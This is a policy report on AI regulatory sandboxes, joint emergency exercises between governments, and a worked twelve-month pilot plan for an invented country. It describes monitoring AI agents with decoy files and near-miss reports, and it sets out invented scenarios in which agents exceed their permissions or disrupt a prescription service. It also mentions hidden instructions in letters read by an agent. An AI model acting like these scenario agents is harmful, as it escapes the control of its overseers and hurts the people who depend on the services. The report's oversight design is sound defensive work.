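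Spain opened a working sandbox in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems, and in December the Spanish authority published guidelines based on the experience. About a year's work thus produced guidance that companies outside the sandbox can also use. The guidelines are weaker evidence about safety, since they can be clear and widely read without making any system less dangerous. Germany simulated a sandbox before opening a real one. The simulation began in May 2025 and its final report followed in March 2026, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from the Bundesnetzagentur, the country's network regulator. The Commission now encourages such trial runs even in countries that have not yet formally appointed their authorities.

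The main duties on stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027. If a country opened its sandbox on the last day the new deadline allows and a firm applied the same day, three months of assessment and six of testing would end in May 2028, five months after the duties began. Countries that want firms to learn the rules before those rules take effect need to open their sandboxes by early 2027.

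EU countries can also share a sandbox, and a memorandum of understanding is enough to set one up. Participation in one country's sandbox is supposed to have the same legal effect throughout the Union, which would spare a firm from repeating the exercise in every other member state. But Marcelin warns that companies might deliberately choose less stringent sandboxes. Mutual recognition would then extend the result of a weak test to the whole Union. The Commission's answer is common selection criteria and templates. To check whether these are enough, two countries could each assess the other's first three exit reports and record whether they would have reached the same findings.

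### What the financial sandbox did for firms

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance, so it can only suggest what an AI sandbox might do. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority received 146 applications in its first two rounds and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to test. It reported in 2017 that about 90 percent of the firms that finished testing in the first round were moving towards a wider launch. But the regulator had picked promising firms, and many might have launched anyway.

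Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues tried to separate the sandbox's effect from the regulator's skill at choosing promising firms. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), their working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox than comparable firms that had not entered, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 percent.

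The method is called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed for firms that entered, then subtract the change over the same period for firms that did not:

Effect = (entrants after − entrants before) − (others after − others before)

In an invented example, firms in the first round raise an average of £1.0 million a year before entering and £1.5 million afterwards, while firms that have not entered go from £0.9 million to £1.2 million over the same period. The entrants gained £0.5 million and the others £0.3 million, so the estimated effect of the sandbox is £0.2 million. A simple before-and-after comparison would put the effect at £0.5 million, although £0.3 million of that came from a good year for the whole industry.

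The British sandbox admitted firms in successive rounds, so the researchers could compare early entrants with firms that the regulator accepted later. Both groups had passed the same selection, which addresses much of the concern that the regulator chose firms that were already likely to succeed.

The study can't fully separate the sandbox's effect from the influence of when firms choose to apply. A firm that is about to expand may seek a sandbox place and new investors in the same month. The findings are also consistent with two explanations of how a sandbox might help firms raise money. Investors may have learned something true about the firms from the regulator's scrutiny, or the firms may have faced lower regulatory costs and less uncertainty.

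For a government worried about frontier AI, the larger problem is the choice of outcome. Increased investment shows that a sandbox helped firms, but it is very weak evidence that the sandbox made products safer or rules better. An AI pilot could use the same method with a more relevant measure. It could admit half of the selected hospitals in January and the rest in July, then compare how often agents in the two groups attempted something outside their permissions between January and June. The July group would need the same logging from January, because otherwise a lower count in that group might only reflect unrecorded attempts.

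### Forty-four applications to a cross-border trial

Financial regulators have also tried to run tests in several countries at once. The Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), a group of regulators that Britain helped to found, opened a trial in early 2019. A firm could apply to test one product with two or more of the 17 participating regulators.

GFIN received 44 applications and picked eight firms to develop test plans. Most of the eight never reached a live test in more than one country. The British sandbox on its own had taken 28 percent of its applicants to testing.

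The design explains much of the shortfall. Each regulator applied its own criteria under its own law, and a firm needed at least two of them to accept it. Suppose each regulator accepted about a third of applicants, as Britain's had, and judged independently. Only about one applicant in nine would satisfy two regulators, and one in 27 would satisfy three. Eight of GFIN's 44 applicants got through, which is more than one in nine, so its members may have been fairly accommodating. Those firms then had to write a plan that met each country's rules on customers, data and licences. Applicants had also had only about a month to apply.

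GFIN responded by introducing a single application form for its next round. This is the second step on this report's scale of coordination outcomes, a modest result for the work of 17 regulators. The regulators did learn from the trial where their procedures clashed, which they probably would not have learned from a conference.

An AI pilot should start smaller, with two regulators and one product that both already want to examine. They would use one form, assess it in one joint meeting, and agree on one test plan with a short annex for each country's law. Either regulator could stop the test in its own territory, but would have to tell the other why within a day. The most useful measure is whether one regulator accepts the other's findings in place of a test it would otherwise have run, which would count as a changed decision, the fourth step on the scale.

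EU countries have a much better chance of making a joint sandbox work than members of the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN) did, because they apply the same AI Act and will use common templates. Two countries outside the EU should first check how much their laws differ on the product they want to test. If the annexes covering those differences turn out longer than the joint plan, the countries would do better to run separate sandboxes and exchange exit reports.

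### Why the gravest risks may never enter a sandbox

A sandbox examines a product that a willing firm wants to sell. But Schwab and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model acquires its dangerous abilities in training, that every system built on it inherits them, and that examining any single application does not reveal them. The hospital agent might reschedule appointments perfectly for six months while the model underneath could help someone attack the hospital's network, and the trial would not reveal this because nobody in it would ask the model to try.

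Sandboxes also come at the wrong time to catch frontier risks. The break-in at Hugging Face and the incidents at Britain's AI Security Institute happened during evaluations, and neither involved a product that a hospital or bank was trying out. Someone could steal a model's weights before a sandbox opens. A developer that expects embarrassing results can also choose not to apply.

Regulatory sandboxes under the EU's AI Act fit frontier AI only loosely, because they are for AI systems and the Act deals with general-purpose models separately. The closest match is an optional sandbox at the EU's AI Office for systems that the Office supervises. These include systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that developed it, so a frontier developer's own agent could qualify. But the Office must give priority to small and medium-sized firms, and frontier developers are larger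 than that.

Deployment can still reveal something about frontier risks, and the objection goes too far if it denies this. The World Internet Conference argues that risks arise from how models use tools and fit into organisations as well as from what they produce. A model that behaves well in a laboratory may behave differently when an administrator gives it the wrong password. Fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries in the Conference's survey had relatively stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment. A sandbox is a reasonable place to develop that ability.

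### A sandbox for agents

A sandbox designed for frontier risks would test how an AI agent behaves and whether its developer is honest about that behaviour. Suppose a government recruits a frontier developer and three organisations (a hospital group, a tax office and a water company) to try an agent on their IT help desks. The agent resets passwords and installs updates, so it needs access that would make a loss of control serious. The water company keeps it away from the systems that run the pumps.

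For the first two months, the agent only proposes actions, and staff carry them out. For the next two, it acts after a person approves. In the last two, it acts alone on a fixed list of systems. The regulator decides whether each organisation may move to the next stage, and an organisation that has not submitted its logs stays at its current stage. The host also follows the containment duties that apply to pre-release tests.

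Every participant signs a contract that requires them to report near misses, including any attempt by the agent to exceed its permissions, even if a safeguard blocked it. They must report within 72 hours, using the form from the national reporting pilot. To check that they do, the regulator plants a few decoys, such as a file of false passwords that the agent has no reason to open, and knows at once when an agent uses one. If no report arrives within 72 hours, the regulator learns that the organisation is either not monitoring the agent well enough or not reporting candidly, and it can pause the trial.

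Near misses matter here because serious harm may be too rare to show up in a six-month trial. If each organisation gives the agent 55 tasks a day, it will handle about 30,000 in total over that period. If it causes serious harm once in a million tasks, the chance of seeing this happen during the trial is only about 3 percent, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that the agent is safe. If near misses are a hundred times as common, at one in 10,000 tasks, the trial has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one. Both rates are invented, and the calculation treats tasks as independent, although real failures can cluster, as they did in the tests at Britain's institute.

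This design answers part of the objection, because it tests an agent with serious access instead of a harmless product and produces warnings before anyone is hurt. Reports of a fault in the agent would also help every other country where the developer sells it, so reports that meet the incident channel's trigger should go through that channel.

Unwilling firms are harder to recruit. A government can make participation a condition of selling agents to public bodies, which requires a procurement rule but usually no new AI law. This gives firms a commercial reason to join, although those with little public business could still stay away.

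The trial still begins after the developer has trained the model and decided to offer it. To start earlier, the regulator would have to supervise the developer's own staff as they use unreleased agents in their daily work. The regulator would then see near misses before the agents went on sale. This experiment would be more valuable, but only a country that hosts a frontier developer could easily run it, and the developer would have to give officials access to some of its most sensitive systems.

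Even then, evaluators would have to test directly whether a model can assist with a biological weapon, because a help desk or an office full of programmers would not reveal it. A government that has enough staff for only one pilot, and mainly fears what the next model will be able to do, should spend the year on testing access and leave the sandbox for later. The agent sandbox suits a government that already expects to put agents into hospitals and tax offices. It will have to learn how they fail there in any case, and six supervised months are a less risky way to do so than an ordinary rollout.

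## Rehearsing an AI emergency with other governments

A supervised trial can show officials how an AI agent fails, but not how two governments would behave if an agent did serious damage and nobody knew who was running it. Governments can rehearse such an emergency. The cheapest way is a tabletop exercise, in which officials only talk through what they would do.

In a live drill, officials send real messages through real systems. A player at a tabletop exercise can just say "we would call country A", but in a drill she has to dial the number and see whether anyone answers. Tabletop exercises are better for testing judgement and authority, while drills are better for testing equipment and habits.

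A joint exercise can combine the two. Each country's players stay in their own capital, contact the other side only through the real incident channel, and mark every message EXERCISE. Observers can then time how long the first contact takes instead of listening to players describe it.

### Building the exercise

The organisers first choose a decision to test, such as whether country A's duty officer may warn country B when a developer only suspects that its agent is responsible. Without a decision to test, players are likely to drift into a general discussion of AI. *Infinite Potential*, from the research organisation RAND, describes exercises in which players act as senior members of the US National Security Council and must finish with a recommendation to the president.

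The players should be the people who would make the decision in a real emergency, including whoever covers for them at night. About ten per country is enough:

- the duty officer and the head of the cyber-response team
- an official who can commit the minister
- someone from the foreign ministry and a press officer
- a specialist from the AI safety institute
- managers from the affected service in B, and from a developer in A

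Both countries should send people of similar rank, since a mismatch between technical and political staff hampered the 2024 talks between the United States and China in Geneva. Leaving departments out also does harm. Participants in a large European cyber exercise in 2024 later told the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, that involving only certain departments had weakened their decisions.

Two or three people from each country then write the scenario and keep it secret from the players. They should ask an engineer whether an agent could do what the script describes, because players who find a technical error will argue about it instead of playing. The writers can also prepare a few changes to the facts, as Gomez and colleagues did when they tested reporting criteria on ten AI incidents and varied each case to see what would change its classification.

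Organisers send the players new information at set times, in messages called injects. Each inject should force a decision. Some should go to only one country, so that the other learns of them only if somebody passes them on. When a room is stuck, it is better for the facilitator to wait 20 minutes, record that nobody made the call, and then supply the missing fact so that the exercise can continue.

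Each room needs two observers from outside the offices being tested. They write down what players did and when, and leave the question of why for the discussion afterwards.

For every fault, the review should give a repair, a named official, a deadline and a way of checking the result. An invented example is: "By 30 June, Ms Okafor, head of the duty desk, will obtain written authority for night staff to warn partners, and B will test it with an unannounced message in July." "The ministry will improve coordination" is too vague to count as a repair. The review should appear within a few weeks. ENISA (2024) took nearly six months, until 10 December, to publish its report on that June's exercise, and a delay that long would use up half of a one-year pilot.

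### A worked scenario

In this invented scenario, an AI agent from country A disrupts the electronic prescription service in country B. A's government has funded the agent's developer, so it has a reason to protect the developer. For the first two days, neither government can establish who or what is responsible.

| Scenario time | New information | Decision it forces | What observers record |
|---|---|---|---|
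| Monday, 08:00 | To B only: a third of pharmacies cannot open prescriptions | Is this a technical fault or an emergency, and should B tell A? | Who takes charge, and the time to first contact with A |
| Monday, 16:00 | To B only: an intruder is changing access rules faster than a person could type, through servers rented in a third country | Should B ask A whether any developer recognises the activity? | Time until B reaches someone in A who can question developers |
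| Tuesday, 09:00 | To both: a newspaper in B quotes an unnamed official who blames A's intelligence service | What should each government say publicly, and should it consult the other first? | Public statements that conflict on a point of fact |
| Tuesday, 20:00 | To A only: a developer suspects one of its agents but wants until morning to check | Should A warn B before the developer is sure? | Time from the developer's call to A's warning, and how certain A claims to be |
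| Wednesday, 08:00 | To both: logs confirm that the agent did it. The developer can stop it at once, but the only copy of the new access keys is in the agent's working memory | When should the developer stop the agent, and who saves the keys and tells the public? | Whether both countries carry out the same plan |

The exercise fits into four hours, with 20 minutes for the briefing, 30 for each development, a ten-minute break and an hour for the first discussion. Observers time the players in real minutes, although the scenario clock jumps between rounds. These timings show where people hesitated, but only a live drill can measure how long the same call would take at four in the morning.

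The first two developments test whether B will ask for help before it knows much. A player may reasonably object that contacting A would warn the attacker if A were responsible. B could address this by sending only the internet addresses and withholding its investigators' findings.

For Tuesday's newspaper story, each press officer has ten minutes to write a three-sentence statement. An observer compares the two statements on the cause, whether the attack is continuing, who is affected, what patients should do, and who is responsible. If B announces a foreign attack while A describes a local computer fault, the statements conflict on the cause and on responsibility. If either officer instead writes "We do not yet know" on those points, there is no conflict. The observer also notes whether each officer tells patients how to get their medicine, because the statements can be consistent and still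 be useless to someone who needs insulin.

The organisers most want to test whether A warns B on Tuesday evening or waits until morning. An early warning could embarrass a company that turns out to be innocent, but if A waits, B may spend the night preparing to retaliate against the wrong culprit.

Wednesday's choice has no obvious right answer. Stopping the agent limits further damage but could lose the keys and keep the pharmacies shut longer. Observers should judge whether the two countries agreed on who would act and whether anyone consulted the people running the prescription service.

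If the players do well, the organisers can repeat the last round with an agent that runs on a model anyone can download and whose operator is unknown. No developer can stop this agent, so the players have to find other options, such as asking the company that rents out the servers it runs on to disconnect them.

If A and B are rivals, the exercise needs to be more cautious. Each side will worry that the other is studying its weaknesses, and players may act out an official position instead of doing what they would really do. The organisers can reduce the worry by inventing the affected service and its defences. They can do less about the role-playing of official positions, so the results are mainly evidence about procedures and wording.

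### AI exercises up to late 2026

No government appears to have published results from an AI emergency exercise held jointly with another government in 2025 or 2026. Some joint exercises have probably taken place, since several countries in the World Internet Conference survey earned credit for joining a multinational exercise with an AI scenario. Even so, the survey lists cross-border exercises and improvement through post-incident reviews among the most evident gaps.

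The best-documented early example is a four-hour exercise that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, led on 13 June 2024 about a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. More than 50 AI experts, including some from other governments, took part at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) lists 13 companies, the FBI and the National Security Agency among the participants. CISA did not disclose what the simulated incident was, so outsiders cannot judge how difficult the exercise was.

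The exercise produced a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. CISA planned to release it at the end of 2024 and then test it in a second exercise. Instead, the second exercise took place in September 2024 and the playbook came out in January 2025, so the players can only have tested a draft. The playbook lists what a company should report and explains what CISA will do with the information, but using it is voluntary. On the coordination scale, the playbook is a common format, and it reaches the second step only if the partners have adopted it. Evidence for a higher step would be a real incident in which a company used the playbook and another organisation acted on the warning.

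Three later exercises put senior European officials under more political pressure. RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed them for Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each country appears to have had its own session, so the exercises did not test how the three governments would work together. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which removed the government's leverage over the technology.

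Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, officials spent time debating what they were facing. They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on its developer. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Participants were also unsure whether to share intelligence with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. These are themes from discussions, and Shamir and colleagues do not report how quickly or how well anyone performed, but they are useful to scenario writers because they show which decisions officials found hard.

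RAND has also run four exercises on a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Working out who was responsible emerged as key to shaping the international response, which supports leaving the origin unclear in the prescription scenario. But the players represented only the American government. On 6 May 2026, the UN's computing centre also held an AI crisis simulation in Geneva for cybersecurity and technology staff from the UN system and other international bodies (UNICC, 2026).

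Finance ministries may run the first large exercise between governments. On 15 October 2026, finance ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed to hold tabletop exercises on frontier AI, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. A Japanese official said the results would test existing protocols and lead to revised manuals. Private banks may take part in some simulations. Two days later, EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported that officials had not announced a date.

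One exercise outside AI dealt with the problem of conflicting public statements. In July 2026, South Korean and American military commands met with South Korean ministries, police and the broadcasting regulator to rehearse a response to foreign disinformation in a crisis. They practised aligning what the two allies tell the public, according to The Korea Herald's *Allies hold 1st tabletop exercise against wartime disinformation*. Military officials were considering adding the lessons to the allies' annual exercise the following month, where they would be tested again.

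### Larger rehearsals in cybersecurity and health

Europe's cyber agencies have far more experience, although their exercises are not evidence about AI emergencies. ENISA has organised the Cyber Europe exercises since 2010, normally every two years. It cancelled the 2020 exercise because of the pandemic and held the eighth in June 2026. Each exercise simulates attacks that grow from technical incidents into a crisis affecting several countries.

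About 5,000 people took part in the exercise on 19 and 20 June 2024. The organisers ran it from a control centre in Athens, while most players joined online from their own organisations, including electricity networks, gas storage companies and data centres. Actors played journalists and government spokespeople.

ENISA's observers found that energy companies reported incidents to their national authorities effectively, but saw no evidence that companies exchanged information with their counterparts in other countries. In a part of the scenario involving a gas storage incident between two member states, the observers found no clear evidence that the authorities receiving the reports had asked whether other countries were affected. Some response teams did name affected countries, but it was unclear how they had reached that conclusion. There was also no procedure for activating emergency measures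 in a cross-border gas incident.

Someone could act on each of these findings, which makes them more useful than a general call for cooperation. For example, a government preparing for AI incidents could add one compulsory question to its duty officer's form: "Which other countries might this affect, and how do you know?"

The 2026 edition, on 10 and 11 June, had a similar number of participants and simulated attacks on railways and ports. Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine joined as partner countries, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026). Players had to use the EU's 2025 plan for dividing responsibilities in a cyber crisis, which was the plan's first test across the Union. They also practised the actual procedure for requesting help from a reserve of private response firms, as ENISA's *Cyber Europe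 2026* (2026) describes. An AI exercise could likewise make players fill in the real request for a developer's logs.

The WHO held its Polaris II exercise on 22 and 23 April 2026. More than 600 health emergency experts from 26 countries and areas took part, along with 25 partner agencies. They responded to a fictional outbreak that had reached 27 countries. WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026) reports that Brunei tested disease surveillance linked to its airport and then reviewed traveller monitoring with neighbouring countries, while Malaysia dealt with simulated staff shortages. Partner organisations answered a survey that helped the players match countries' needs with available support.

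In the scenario, the WHO had already declared an international emergency. That suits practising how to send staff and supplies, but it skips the awkward earlier stage when a government must decide whether to report something uncertain. An AI exercise should start before anyone knows there is an emergency.

The first Polaris exercise, in April 2025, involved more than 15 countries, and the WHO used their recommendations to design the second. The series is growing and adapting, but it is harder to tell whether the countries are coordinating better, because the WHO's account a week after Polaris II offered participants' own statements about its value. Officials from the Philippines and Malaysia said the exercise had shown the importance of sharing information, but they probably believed that beforehand. The WHO planned to combine the findings in a later report.

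### Feeling ready and being ready

After Cyber Europe 2024, 92 percent of the players in ENISA's analysis felt that the exercise had significantly improved their cybersecurity readiness. The analysis covered at least 64 percent of all players. If it covered exactly 64 percent and none of the others felt any improvement, the share would fall to about 59 percent (0.92 × 0.64). Even a complete survey would record only how people felt after two intense days with colleagues, which is not strong evidence that their readiness improved.

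ENISA also noticed a gap between how prepared players felt and how prepared they were, especially among newcomers. About 60 percent of returning players felt prepared or extremely prepared to play, compared with 30 percent of first-timers. The survey cannot show whether practice explains the difference, because confident organisations may also be more likely to come back.

The players' optimism and the observers' criticism can both be justified. An engineer may have become better at isolating an infected server even though her company still didn't tell anyone in the next country. A pilot meant to improve coordination should therefore give more weight to the messages participants sent across the border than to their average satisfaction score.

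Reviews of health exercises have found much the same weakness in the evidence. In 2004, Hsu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of hospital training for mass-casualty incidents. Drills helped staff learn procedures and find problems, but the studies were too weak and too varied to show which training worked best. In 2017, Skryabina and colleagues reviewed research on health emergency exercises more broadly. Participants commonly reported better knowledge and confidence, and exercises exposed gaps in plans, but the reviewers found much less evidence on whether organisations then fixed those gaps or responded better to a real emergency.

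Real emergencies provide some evidence on whether exercises help, though only from individual cases. On 17 December 2019, South Korean disease specialists held a tabletop exercise in which a family returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. They worked out how to identify a new virus and test for it, and officials later told Reuters that they had used this work when the first coronavirus cases arrived in January. The exercise probably saved time, but South Korea had also reformed its laboratories and testing rules after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, so the exercise doesn't fully explain the country's quick start.

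Britain's experience was worse. In October 2016, more than 900 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that the country could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic and identified 22 lessons. According to evidence given to Britain's Covid-19 inquiry, officials had fully acted on only eight of them by June 2020. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from the work. Nobody can know how much fully acting on the other 14 would have helped against a different virus, but the exercise had found the weaknesses it was meant to find.

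Overall, the evidence suggests that exercises are good at finding faults and can speed up a response if officials use what they learned. The evidence that taking part makes a government respond better is much weaker.

### Scripted success and unfinished repairs

Organisers have reasons to want an exercise to go well. A minister may be watching, and partners who feel humiliated may not return. The simplest ways to ensure success are to write a scenario the existing plan can handle or to send players the script in advance.

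In Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in 2002, a retired general named Paul Van Riper commanded the simulated enemy and sank 16 American warships in a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do next, and he gave up his command in protest. They had some justification, because thousands of people still had other things to practise. But an exercise that restarts under tighter rules can't show that the original plan would have worked.

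Organisers of an AI exercise can protect themselves by writing down, before it starts, what would count as failure. In the prescription scenario, A would fail if it did not warn B during Tuesday evening's round. If the facilitator has to step in, the review should record it. If every player meets every target, the scenario was probably too easy, and the next one should be harder.

Fixing the problems an exercise reveals is the other weak point. ENISA's report on Cyber Europe 2024 assigns an owner and a deadline to eight improvements, which is better than in many reviews. But all eight concern the exercise itself, such as giving players feedback, sending out technical information earlier and building a dashboard to track injects (the scripted events players respond to). The report assigns no owner or deadline for creating the missing procedure for cross-border gas incidents.

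ENISA explains that its mandate lets it advise countries and companies but in most cases not make them act. It therefore offers to help them replay parts of the scenario and test their repairs. This is a good idea, but it only works if they accept the offer. The 2026 exercise moved on to railways and ports, so it could not show whether anyone had fixed the problem with gas.

Partners in a one-year pilot can avoid much of this by scheduling the second exercise before they hold the first. The second should come four to six months later and test the same weaknesses with a different story, so that players can't rely on remembered answers. For example, if A's duty officer lacked authority to send a warning in the spring exercise, the autumn one might have an AI agent disrupt a port, and the officer would again have to decide at night, on incomplete evidence, whether to send a warning. Between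 the two exercises, B sends the unannounced messages to check individual repairs.

Each named official should report in person on whether the repair is finished. Those who have not finished should say what stopped them, since a missing budget calls for a different response from a forgotten task. Ministers need these reports before deciding whether to renew the pilot, even if nearly everyone left the exercise feeling better prepared.

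## A worked twelve-month plan for one country and its partners

A government that runs several pilots in one year has to coordinate them, because they share staff, forms and partners. The example here is invented, and so are its numbers unless a source is named.

Norvia has 20 million people, an AI safety institute with 25 staff, and a national cyber-response team that works around the clock. No company there builds frontier models. Norvia has three partners. B is a neighbour with an institute of about the same size. C is home to a frontier developer whose models Norvian banks and hospitals use. D is nine time zones away, so many of Norvia's daytime messages will arrive there at night.

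At the end of the year, Norvia's digital ministry will ask parliament to make near-miss reporting compulsory if voluntary reports have led to at least two warnings that operators acted on. It will make its incident line to partners permanent if, in the final drill, a warning reaches the affected organisation in half the time it took in the baseline drill.

### Why national reporting comes first

Norvia will start with national incident reporting, then add test messages between contact points, a joint evaluation of an open-weight model, and a tabletop exercise.

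Norvia starts with the reporting pilot because officials will learn which hospitals run which software, and whom to call there, as they sign up organisations. A country without a frontier developer might prefer to start with the incident line, since its most important warnings will probably come from abroad, but those warnings are of little use without these contacts.

The partners also need information to send each other. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin argue the same about the communication line between the United States and China in a commentary for the Slovenian newspaper Delo. No American federal law requires developers to report safety incidents to the government, and the White House accord of September 2026 sets no deadlines for reporting them.

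For the joint evaluation, an open-weight model is the safest choice because no developer or foreign government can withdraw access halfway through. All four governments want to know whether an agent built on the model can safely read letters from the public, some of which may contain hidden instructions. They should test one agent with a few simple tools, because institutes that have never worked together will already have enough variation to deal with. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds more sources of variation.

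They should also reuse existing test software where they can. The American institute and Scale AI announced a partnership in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the partnership's first product was a set of 600 chemistry questions. The questions came out after the institute changed its name again, in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale may not have worked on them the whole time, but the gap of more than a year and a half suggests that a specialist benchmark may be hard to write within a one-year pilot.

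Norvia should not run a sandbox in its first year, because it would take most of the year and need a regulator's staff as well as the institute's. Even Britain, with far more money, was only scoping a sandbox for cybersecurity agents in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If a Norvian ministry has already decided to give an agent access to a live system that year, a sandbox should replace the joint evaluation, because the institute could not staff both.

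### The schedule

The year starts only after three months of preparation, during which lawyers check what the institute may keep confidential and the partners agree in writing to take part.

| Month | National reporting | Incident line | Joint evaluation | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopt the form and trigger | Baseline drill | | |
| 2 | Sign agreements, accept first reports | Exchange contact details | | |
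| 3 | **First decision point** | Classify 40 shared cases | Choose the model and write test letters | |
| 4 | Monthly bulletins begin | Weekly test messages begin | Build a closed test network | |
| 5 | Continue | Continue | Short trial run | Begin the script |
| 6 | Continue | **Second decision point** | Main test | Finish the script |
| 7 | Continue | Retest any weak contact point | Compare logs and settle differences | Brief the observers |
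| 8 | Continue | Carry the exercise messages | Send results to ministries | Hold the exercise |
| 9 | Draft a law | Draft a permanent agreement | **Third decision point** | Assign and begin repairs |
| 10 | Continue | Unannounced checks of repairs | Finish any late work | Finish repairs |
| 11 | Future owners take over | Future owners run the final drill | Publish | Check the last repairs |
| 12 | Ministers decide | Ministers decide | | |

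The tabletop exercise depends on the incident line because the players will use it to reach each other. If the line is late, the exercise can move to month 9 but no later, because officials need time to fix problems before the final drill. That drill replaces a second tabletop exercise, which Norvia can't afford this year.

The joint evaluation does not depend on the reporting pilot or the line, so it can go ahead even if either is delayed. Five months is a cautious allowance for it. The institutes' Network ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and the first took about two months. But several of the Network's members were much larger than Norvia's institute and could divide the work among more people.

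Norvia can borrow some American wording for its trigger. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two American security agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, summarises this as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or attacker. Using the same term would make reporting easier for American developers. But "significant" is as vague as "serious", so the form should still include a question about whether the agent went outside its authorised scope.

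### Staff and costs

The plan needs 72 months of staff time, or six full-time people for a year.

| Role | Months of work |
|---|---|
| Pilot lead | 12 |
| Two incident analysts | 24 |
| AI specialist on call for the duty desk | 6 |
| Three evaluation engineers, months 3 to 7 | 15 |
| Three people to check the automated grading, for one month | 3 |
| Lawyer, half-time | 6 |
| Exercise planner, half-time | 6 |
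| **Total** | **72** |

If ministries lend the lawyer, the planner and the people who check the grading, the other roles will take up about a fifth of the institute's staff time. The cyber-response team's night shifts cost nothing extra because Norvia already pays for them. Borrowing staff is also quicker than hiring, which could easily take until month 4.

The cost estimate covers only Norvia's share. The unit prices are assumptions, and a real ministry should replace them with its own pay scales and suppliers' quotes.

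| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 years of work × $180,000 | $1,080,000 |
| Computing | 16 AI chips × 24 hours × 60 days × $3 an hour | $69,120 |
| Secure hosting | 12 months × $8,000, plus a $40,000 security check | $136,000 |
| Travel | 14 trips × $3,000 | $42,000 |
| Subtotal | | $1,327,120 |
| Reserve | 20 percent of the subtotal | $265,424 |
| **Total** | | **$1,592,544** |

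Eight of the trips are for two planning meetings, with four people travelling to each. The other six take two observers to each partner's capital for the exercise, while the players stay at home.

Staff make up about four-fifths of the subtotal, so errors in the other prices matter much less. Doubling the cost of computing would raise the total by only about 5 percent. For comparison, IFP has recommended a budget of $84 million and 184 staff for the American institute, or about $457,000 per person, including computing and contracts. At that rate, Norvia's six people would cost about $2.7 million, which would replace the separate items in the table.

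Real budgets show how large a commitment this is. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the American institute had $11.0 million and that the administration had asked Congress to raise this to $28.0 million for the 2027 financial year, a request still before Congress in June 2026. A letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), gives the current figure as $10 million. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), gave its institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, though it described its figures as a guide. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute.

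Norvia's plan would therefore cost about a seventh of the American institute's current budget, but about 2 percent of the British institute's budget before the new money, assuming $1.33 to the pound. A country whose whole institute costs $3 million should probably do only the reporting pilot and the test messages.

Norvia's reserve is mainly for replacing a partner's work on the evaluation. British grants give a rough idea of what that would cost. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that AISI offered outside researchers up to £200,000 per project. That is about $266,000 at the same exchange rate, almost exactly the size of the reserve.

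### The three decision points

| End of month | Measure | Continue | Change | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Signed reporting agreements, out of 10 organisations invited | 7 or more | 4 to 6: shorten the list of reportable events and invite the others again | 3 or fewer: end the reporting pilot and use invented cases for the rest of the plan |
| 6 | Test messages that a person answered within 30 minutes, out of 12 sent to each partner | 10 or more | 7 to 9: the partner moves its contact point to an office with night staff, then takes 12 more tests in six weeks | 6 or fewer: do not rely on this line for real warnings to that partner |
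| 9 | Letters on which Norvia and B got the same result, out of 60 that both used | 54 or more: ministries can use the score | 45 to 53: find the cause before reporting a score | 44 or fewer: publish the method and its faults, but no score |

The ten organisations are three developers, two cloud companies, two banks, two hospital groups and an independent testing firm. The number of agreements alone could hide a serious gap, because with seven agreements and none from a developer, the office could not see most of what happens inside the companies that make the models. If all three developers refuse, the ministry should choose "change" whatever the total.

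Twelve test messages per partner are enough to find a line that doesn't work. If messages succeed or fail independently, a partner that answers only half of them on time has about a 2 percent chance of answering at least ten of the 12 on time, while one that answers 95 percent on time has about a 98 percent chance. The test is much worse at separating good partners from excellent ones, but Norvia doesn't need to do that in month 6.

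Norvia and B test the agent on the same 60 letters in month 6, and C and D help write the letters and read the logs. Matching results don't mean that the agent is safe. If both institutes find that it leaks bank details, the evaluation has worked and the ministries should not buy the agent. Each ministry records whether it intends to buy the agent before the test begins, and records its decision afterwards.

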